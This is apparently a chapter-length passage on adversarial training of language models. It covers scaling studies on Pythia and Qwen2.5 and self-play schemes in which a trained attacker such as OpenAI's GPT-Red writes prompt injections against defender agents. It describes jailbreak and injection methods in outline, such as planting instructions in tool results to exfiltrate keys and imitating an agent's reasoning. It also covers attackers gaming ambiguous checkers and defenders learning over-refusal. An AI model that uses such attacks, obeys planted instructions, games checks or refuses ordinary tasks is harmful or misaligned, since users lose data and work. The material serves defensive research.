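Howe and colleagues used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is well suited to comparing model sizes because all ten sizes were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They turned the models into classifiers, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but they adversarially trained only those with up to 7 billion.

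| Task | What the model decides | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | Both |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | Both |
| Helpful | Which of two AI replies is more helpful | Both |
| Harmless | Which of two AI replies is less harmful | Both |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are the same | Pythia |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | Pythia |

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of them before any attack, so the smaller ones could not be compared fairly. Most classification tasks avoid this problem because even tiny models do well on them without an attack.

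The attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random ten-token strings until one works. GCG searches for a string of ten tokens instead of the usual 20. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step.

Each round of adversarial training had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the model as it now stands, and add the results to a pool.
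2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. At most 800 are attacked ones, and the draw favours recent attacks and those with a high loss.
3. Train on these examples and save the model.

The researchers lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last, because a search of fixed length soon stopped finding anything. To use similar compute at every size, they ran 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia model, 8 on the billion-parameter model and 5 on the largest.

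### Size without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on film reviews and the Harmless task, but not on spam.

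*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and attacks that inserted a sentence worked more often as size increased.

On the refusal task, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more efficiently from the safety training that chat models receive. Their adversarial training runs support that explanation.

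### Fewer examples, more compute

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. Models of all sizes improved at similar rates during training, so larger models that started out more robust kept the same lead.

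### Attacks that training did not include

Robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST and to a GCG search twice as long, about equally well at every model size. Training on random tokens was less useful. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less.

The position of the attack string mattered more. During training, the string always came at the end. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. They ran this test with only one random seed, because changing the start of the text prevents the attacker from reusing earlier computation.

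A pilot on small models could therefore make a method look less effective than it would be on a large model, at least against attacks similar to those used in training. Against less similar attacks, model size did not help within the range tested. The obvious remedy is to vary the string's position during training, but the study did not test this.

### When attacker and defender both double their compute

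Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute $K$. If $p$ is the success rate, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=c\,K^{a}$$

with constants $c$ and $a$ that depend on the model and the task. While success is rare, $p$ itself grows as $K^a$, so a low success rate in a short test can become a high one when the attacker searches for longer.

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attack compute against training compute was below 1 for every model size. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the training compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by only $2^{0.5}\approx1.4$. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then have more than they need.

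However, the attacker's compute figure covers one input, while the defender trains once to protect every input. On the spam task, a typical GCG attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten times that compute cut the rate to under 10%. This favors the defender only if attackers have to run a new search for every input and can't reuse a string.

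As models grew, the attacker's advantage shrank. If that continued, a large enough model would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but none of the models tested had reached that point. Gleave (2024) was less hopeful in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the same project, because defence still took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and larger models are more valuable targets even though they are harder to exploit. The balance might also change if developers trained with embedding or latent attacks instead of GCG, a possibility Howe and colleagues leave to future work.

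### Measuring the exponent

The original study shows these trends in graphs but does not give an exponent for the compute needed for defence. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated one from the project's public Pythia data. Canale preregistered the reanalysis, fixing the method before looking at the outcomes.

The target was a success rate of at most 10% for a 128-step GCG attack. The model had to meet it at two consecutive tested checkpoints, with accuracy on ordinary inputs within two percentage points of its starting value. On the spam task, the compute needed, including both the attack search and the weight updates, grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

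The number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$. Each example takes compute in proportion to $N$, so the two effects together give roughly $N^{1-0.42}=N^{0.58}$, close to the measured exponent. Absolute cost therefore rises with size. But Pythia's pretraining compute rises as $N^1$, because every model saw the same number of tokens. The share of pretraining compute needed for defence therefore changes as

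$$\frac{N^{0.60}}{N}=N^{-0.40}$$

and it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest in the reanalysis.

### From 12 billion to a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters is about 83 times as large as one with 12 billion. If the spam result held all the way, adversarial training would take

$$\left(\frac{10^{12}}{1.2\times10^{10}}\right)^{0.60}\approx14$$

times the compute. The ends of the interval give 6 and 32. The same calculation for the other tasks gives smaller multiples:

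| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Compute at 1 trillion, relative to 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 14 times (6 to 32) |
| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 9 times (2 to 32) |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 6 times (3 to 11) |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 5 times (2 to 11) |

On the spam estimate, pretraining on a fixed number of tokens would take 83 times as much compute, so the share used for defence would fall to about a sixth. The share would fall further if the larger model also trained on more text, as large models normally do.

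These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the slope of a straight line. The reanalysis data stop at 2.6 billion parameters, so even the 12-billion starting point is outside their range. Starting from 2.6 billion instead, the multiple for the spam task is 36 (range 12 to 104). The model sizes in the data span a factor of about 340, and the extrapolation covers another factor of 385.

The training recipe also changed with model size. Small models trained for more rounds, with attacks that grew stronger more slowly. Canale thinks this may have inflated their cost and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the exponent for them alone was 0.25 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe change lowered the exponent.

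The line may also bend upward. Suppose a model has two kinds of weakness, and for a small model, fixing the first takes 90% of the compute and fixing the second takes 10%. The compute for the first grows as $N^{0.5}$ and the compute for the second grows as $N$, so the slope at that size is $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times1=0.55$. For a model 10,000 times as large, the first part grows 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold, so the total compute grows 1,090-fold. A straight line predicts only 158-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of about seven. Canale proves that any such mixture of power laws with different exponents bends this way. The Pythia data showed a hint of an upward bend, but it was not statistically significant.

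Canale's own experiments on Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, show a similar pattern with the same recipe at every size. The experiments used ordinary corrective training without an attack search. The compute needed to correct undesirable stated attitudes, such as a wish for power, grew with parameter count $N$ as $N^{0.48}$ over the whole range, but as $N^{0.71}$ among models with at least 3 billion parameters. For correcting false answers, the exponent was −0.05 over the whole range and 0.63, with a wide uncertainty interval, among models with at least 7 billion.

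The absolute amounts of compute transfer even less well than the slope. Taken literally, the spam result implies that a trillion-parameter classifier needs $5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs of adversarial training, or about 35 H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The previous section budgeted over 30 times that much compute for a 70-billion-parameter chat model. Classifying spam correctly despite ten added tokens is much easier than refusing every wording of every harmful request.

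### Larger models and cheap attacks

Forecasts also depend on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* compared three attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps and the average compute per request, in trillions of FLOPs, at which half had succeeded. The templates in the last row are ready-made disguises for a request, such as role-play or encoded text.

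| Attack | Success, 0.5 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion | Compute to reach 50%, 0.5 → 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20 → 400 |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 16 → 39 |
| Templates | 99% | 94% | 8 → 23 |

The larger model resisted GCG better but offered little protection against templates or PAIR. The twentyfold rise in compute for GCG overstates the gain in robustness, because each pass through a model 15 times as large takes 15 times the compute. The compute figures also include a judge model that scores the replies and uses about the same amount whatever the target, so the success rates are easier to interpret.

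Results differ for still larger models. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested safety-trained models with harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. For Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. For Llama, it was 65.6% at 1 billion, 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. A developer who saw only the models up to 7 billion parameters could easily have missed how much more resistant to these jailbreaks the largest ones were. The two studies' rates aren't comparable because they used different jailbreaks.

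In the same experiment, wrapping a request multiplied the odds of failure by about 7 to 20 at every model size (an increase of roughly 2 to 3 in log-odds). The 72-billion-parameter model failed on 1.8% of plain requests, so this multiplier predicts that it would fail on 12% to 27% of wrapped ones. The actual rate was at the bottom of that range. If the shift holds for other jailbreaks, a pilot could estimate it on small models and apply it to a large model's failure rate on plain requests.

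### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Researchers have tested scaling laws for adversarial training more thoroughly on images, and the results are sobering. Both main studies used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and attacks that change each pixel slightly.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and found that the best accuracy under attack grew only in proportion to compute to the power of 0.01. At that rate, doubling the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 60.4%. Reaching 71% would take roughly 20 million times as much compute, although the rounded exponent makes that figure very uncertain.

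A curve fitted to one set of training recipes can badly underestimate how well another recipe would do. The best model in the study reached just over 60%, but other researchers had already reached 71%, largely with better training methods and more synthetic images. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one published recipe, they got 59.9% instead of 63.6% and couldn't find the reason.

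Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took account of the training data as well as the size of the model. For a given quality of synthetic images, their main formula for the loss has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ come from fitting the formula to models with 6 to 316 million parameters.

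The formula predicted results for two datasets that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also showed that the previous record-holding model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A 79-million-parameter model trained with the same compute on more images beat it by about a percentage point. With more compute, the group set a new record of 73.7%.

The same law predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly 30,000 times the compute estimated earlier for pretraining a 520-billion-parameter model. Three members of the team tried to classify the images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer showed the original object.

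A pure power law such as $N^{0.60}$ has no floor term like $E$, so it can't be used to tell whether a target is out of reach. Errors by an automatic judge could create a similar floor in chatbot tests, because no amount of training the chatbot would remove them. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* calculates that if its judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of safe replies, the best models' entire failure rate on plain requests could be false alarms.

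### Running a pilot

Much of the advice below follows the protocol that Canale proposes:

1. Choose at least five sizes from one model family, spanning a factor of 100 or more, and start each from its base checkpoint. Use the same data and training procedure throughout.
2. Set the target in advance: a maximum attack success rate, a maximum rate of over-refusal and a maximum loss of general ability. Test with attacks that the training does not use.
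3. Train each size on increasing amounts of adversarial data, for example doubling each time. Record the smallest amount that meets the target and still meets it at the next checkpoint.
4. Keep any size that never meets the target, and fit the line with a method that can treat its cost as "more than this amount". Dropping it would make the trend look better than it is.
5. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, including at the largest size.
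6. Fit the line without the largest model, predict its result and compare. Also calculate the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes, to see whether it is rising.

The repeated runs at the largest size matter because one outlier there can change the slope of the fitted line. When Canale trained Qwen2.5 models not to agree with whatever the user thinks, the cost seemed to jump at 72 billion parameters, but two more runs at that size showed no jump.

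Five sizes still give only a rough estimate of the exponent. If they are evenly spaced on a log scale and span a factor of 100, the 95% interval extends $0.87\,\sigma$ either way, where $\sigma$ is the scatter of the results around the line in natural logarithms of the cost. In the spam data, $\sigma$ was 0.59, which would make the exponent uncertain by about 0.5 either way. Over a hundredfold extrapolation, the forecast could then be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

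Using the same recipe at every model size isolates the effect of size, but settings that work for a small model can fail on a larger one, as happened in the classifier experiments with R2D2. One solution is to tune each size with the same procedure and number of trials. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws for ordinary training appear even in models with a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them requires care.

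Predicting performance on specific tasks is harder than predicting pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance was close to linear in pretraining loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could reverse or erase a trend. Attack success is at least as sensitive to such choices, so the developer should record the judge, reply length, attack budget and fitting method along with the scaling exponent. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling papers, most of which left out details needed to reproduce their results, and offers a checklist for scaling studies.

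Small-model experiments are more reliable for ruling out methods than for predicting how much compute they will need. In the Pythia data, training on random tokens never brought GCG's success rate below 15%, which is enough reason to drop that method before a large run. When predicting compute, developers are safer growing the model about tenfold at a time and refitting the line after each step. Given the interval from the spam data, the error in the slope would change a tenfold forecast by a factor of about 1.5. The developer could also use results from the next model to check whether the line was still straight before committing to the full run.

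## Training an attacker model together with the defender

In the largest adversarial training run that any developer has described, OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections while a group of defender models trained to resist them. The run used neither a token search nor altered vectors. Both sides learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes an attempt, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers call this joint training self-play, even when the attacker and defender are different models.

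### Why large developers favour it

An attacker model writes ordinary text, so its attacks can be placed anywhere text can, including a web page, a file or a tool result. An AI agent may open a page containing an attack many steps into a task, and the damage may come several steps later. An attacker model needs only a check on what the agent finally did, such as whether it sent a file, while the embedding and latent attacks described so far need a prepared harmful answer or a known direction to push towards.

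Training the attacker also requires no gradients through the defender. The developer runs the defender as it would for a user and reads the output, which avoids the problems with hooks, checkpointing and split perturbations. Large developers already use reinforcement learning to train their models on coding, browsing and other tasks, and they can reuse the software and tasks.

Each attack takes fairly little compute. Suppose the attacker tries ten drafts on the defender, and each try takes 20,000 tokens of reading and writing across two models of the same size. At the rule-of-thumb rate of $2N$ FLOPs per token, that comes to $400{,}000N$ FLOPs, about a fiftieth of a full 500-step GCG attack. Most of the compute goes into training the attacker to write good attacks.

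### From alternating rounds to self-play

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker and a target in alternating rounds. Both started as 65-billion-parameter LLaMA models. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, the target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both became training data for the target.

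After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, though the target had started with little safety training. Useful examples were scarce in the first round, when few of the target's answers were good enough to learn from, and again by the last round, when new attacks hardly changed the target.

When the attacker and defender train in alternating rounds, each trains against an opponent that is already out of date. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead uses a single model for both roles and updates them continuously. In each game, the attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model then labels whether the rewritten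 request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses the same number.

Such a game is called zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If $r$ is the judge's score for the defender's answer $y_D$ to the prompt $y_A$, the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ solve

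$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

The team proves that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If the defender's answer to some prompt had a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee covers only answers that the judge model labels unsafe, and real training runs may never reach an equilibrium.

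The experiments covered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Ready-made jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset worked 37.2% of the time, down from 74.2%, while they worked 50.5% of the time on a model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. An attack spread over several conversation turns still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%. The average improvement on tests with harmful requests was 33% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 40% at 7 billion and 45% at 14 billion, so the benefit did not shrink with size.

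Self-play alone made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o's answers dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers brought the win rate back up to 38.1%, but it also raised the success rate of the WildJailbreak prompts from 27.2% to the 37.2% given above.

The team also compared Self-RedTeam with LAT on Llama 3.1 8B. The LAT model resisted nearly every attack but answered only 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests. Sheshadri's LAT model had answered nearly all harmless requests in a different test, so the comparison is probably stronger evidence of how hard LAT is to tune than of which method is better.

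### Separate models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both main features of Self-RedTeam. If the same weights are trained as both attacker and defender, the finished defender can be prompted to write harmful attacks. The safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, on the other hand, refused to play the attacker at all, so the group used a version with its refusals removed.

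AdvGame avoids zero-sum rewards because they make the attacker's job too easy. Under zero-sum rewards, an attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, and the defender learns little about real attacks. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless request only if the defender declines, so neither side gains anything from gibberish.

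At each step the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge model picks the better of each pair, because language models are more reliable at comparing two texts than at grading one. Both models then learn from these preferences using a form of DPO.

The table gives Paulus and colleagues' results. The first three rows for each model are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless but suspiciously worded requests that the model answered.

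| Model | Test | Before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| | WildJailbreak | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

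AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, which writes readable prompts as AdvGame's own attacker does. GCG still worked about a quarter of the time against both methods, since neither trains on unreadable strings. On Llama, both also refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. The Self-RedTeam model in this comparison is a copy that Paulus and colleagues trained from the public code. The original team reports that its own Llama model complied with 93.6% of such requests, so small differences in the training recipe seem to matter a good deal.

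The group then removed one feature of AdvGame at a time on Qwen2.5-7B and measured the success of the WildJailbreak prompts again:

| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker that learns only the output format | 16.6% |
| Judge that grades answers one at a time | 30.8% |
| No averaging of recent weights when generating text | 49.5% |

Training the attacker halved the attack success rate, but the judge and the averaging made a larger difference. It hardly helped against HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with the trained attacker and 5.1% without it. A developer who sees weak results from self-play should therefore check the judge and the stability of training before assuming the attacker is the problem.

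Each self-play run had a limit of 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. MixAT took about two H200-hours on a model of similar size. Self-play therefore takes a lot of compute to make small models robust against jailbreaks. The main reason to use it is for agents and tool use, where there are few good results from the continuous methods.

### One iteration of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI starts both sides from models that already reason step by step before answering. Each iteration has seven steps:

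1. Sample an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the group.
2. Choose a place to insert the attack, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal, such as getting the agent to post a secret key to an outside server. The attacker also receives some context, for example the user's last message.
3. Let the attacker work. It drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them, then submits a final version. The trial runs don't count towards anyone's reward.
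4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid one gets a reward of zero.
5. Put the attack in its place and let the defender carry on from there.
6. Work out the rewards for both sides.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

In step 3 the attacker has a terminal and a tool for calling the defender. It writes a draft into a file, and the tool returns what the defender did with it, often with the probabilities the defender gave to each token and comments from judge models. The attacker can then edit the file, or write a program that tests many variants at once. OpenAI tested this approach using an attacker without special training. Revising one attack based on earlier results broke more test cases than sending the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of calls.

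The attacker in training has more access than a real one usually has, since outsiders can rarely see a commercial agent's full record of actions or its token probabilities. The extra access makes it a stronger attacker, which helps training but makes its success rates a poor estimate of everyday risk.

Step 4 checks each attack because an attacker could easily win by cheating. In most settings, the attacker is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. It may not change a user's own instruction file or the tool itself. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits and, in some environments, that it also meets a length limit or follows a required data format.

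### Asymmetric rewards

For an injection hidden in a tool result, OpenAI checks separately whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. The attacker's reward depends only on the first, while the defender must both resist the attack and complete the task to be rewarded. An agent that stops work at the first sign of trouble therefore gets no reward, even though the attack failed. With a zero-sum reward, the same agent would get full reward and learn to stop whenever a document looked odd.

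The reward rules differ between environments. When a user tries to override a developer's instruction, the defender usually either obeys the instruction or breaks it, so the rewards are often symmetric. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

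### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

Most of the environments began as tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities. The converted task pauses at a tool call and lets the attacker edit one marked part, such as a calendar entry, the text of a website or a file in a code repository. In some environments, the attacker instead has to produce an image, such as a scanned receipt with the right totals but an extra instruction. Each new kind of task that developers add to train abilities can also become an attack environment with little extra work.

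For conflicts between instructions, OpenAI expanded an earlier dataset. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on the instruction hierarchy, the principle that a model should obey system and developer messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. In each task, a high-priority message contains a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-priority message has an empty slot for the attack. A short program can check whether the model broke the rule, so this part of training needs no judge model.

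Simple rules also make failures easier to interpret, because a model that breaks a complicated instruction under attack may just be bad at following complicated instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on the dataset while an attacker produced new examples. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They name over-refusal as one of the shortcuts models learn in this kind of training, but report that helpfulness improved on their general safety tests.

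Attackers also find weaknesses in the programs that check the defender's answers. In one of OpenAI's environments, the rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. If nobody removes these cases, the defender is penalised for reasonable behaviour and the attacker need not look for real weaknesses.

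### Trained attackers compared with frozen ones

OpenAI tested whether the attacker needs to learn, using the IH-Challenge tasks and a small model from the GPT-5 series as the defender. It compared three attackers: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. OpenAI shows only a graph of averages, without exact numbers, but the result agrees with the smaller benefit that Paulus and colleagues measured.

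During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats planted instructions as its own plan. Later versions of the attacker also succeeded more often than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, which suggests the attacker was not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

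### Why attackers settle on one trick

Self-RedTeam trained a small attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of a list of 35. When the defender trained too, in self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. OpenAI saw the same loss of variety in attackers that trained alone, and often also saw it in self-play when there was only one defender.

The usual training algorithm helps explain the collapse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the attacker write a group of $K$ attacks on the same task and compares them with one another. Attack $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

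$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely. If one attack in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

Against a strong defence, every attempt in nearly every group fails, so the attacker learns mostly from the few successes. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker then copies the wording of those successes, its output becomes more uniform, and it stops finding other attacks that work. To counter this, their tool, PISmith, rewards randomness in the attacker's writing whenever that randomness falls below a threshold, and multiplies the advantage of rare successes, for example by a factor of up to five.

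To give the attacker more successes to learn from, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained it against an easy model and a hard one at the same time, with partial reward for breaking either. An attacker trained only on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded in 98% of test cases. Their tool, RL-Hammer, reached a 72% success rate against GPT-5.

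RL-Hammer's attacks had a high success rate but little variety. In one run, it learned to put the same polite sentences before and after any malicious request, and those sentences still worked when used without the attacker model. Wen and colleagues then tried four diversity rewards, based on differences in wording or on measured similarity of meaning. The attacker often earned these rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

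OpenAI's remedy is to use many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick works on all of them. In one test, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. These attacks did not always work on the other defenders, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. OpenAI did not report whether defenders become more robust when the attacker faces nine opponents instead of one.

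### The scale of GPT-Red and its results as an attacker

The final GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained in all of these environments against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the run used a similar amount of compute to a production model's reinforcement learning, but gives no figure in FLOPs or GPU-hours. By contrast, all of Wen's experiments ran on a single machine with H200 GPUs and used 310 training examples.

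OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

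Some of GPT-Red's lead also comes from the chance to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human contestants with a single attempt and did much better once it could query the target. The lead was measured against GPT-5.1, which was an easier target than later models because OpenAI had not yet trained its models on attacks from strong automated attackers.

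Results in other settings do suggest that training helped beyond what the tools provided. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tools on ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

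OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, which avoids releasing a defender that can also write attacks. This separation also means that GPT-5.6 was not GPT-Red's self-play partner. Self-play produced GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 became much more robust through a more ordinary form of adversarial training on GPT-Red's attacks.

### More attacks, weaker defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, which found that collecting training attacks with the tool that finds the most can backfire. The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that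 were in neither training set.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence. A gap of eight among 40 tasks could be luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The tasks were also deliberately hard. Simple attacks had worked on all of them before any retraining, so the rates don't describe typical use.

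The researchers blame repetition, at least partly. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, it reused it on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. By the researchers' own measure, both collections of attacks stopped gaining much variety early in training. PISmith's attacks came from about 385 tasks and RL-Hammer's from about 187, so drawing on more tasks evidently did not make up for whatever PISmith's collection lacked.

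The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when an attack works and uses a technique it has not found before. Suppose four attacks in a group of eight succeed, one with a new technique. Without a bonus, GRPO gives all four the same advantage, 1. If the bonus equals the basic reward, the new technique gets an advantage of about 2.0 and the three familiar ones get about 0.5 each, so the new one has nearly four times the influence on what the attacker learns. Changing capital letters earns no bonus, because the technique stays the same. Requiring the attack to work also rules out the other failure that OpenAI described in earlier work on automated attackers, which is producing attacks that are new but useless.

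PIPETTE also trains the defender to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This is meant to stop the agent from abandoning the task whenever a document looks suspicious. Without attacks, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's training, these figures don't show how much the bonus for new techniques helped by itself.

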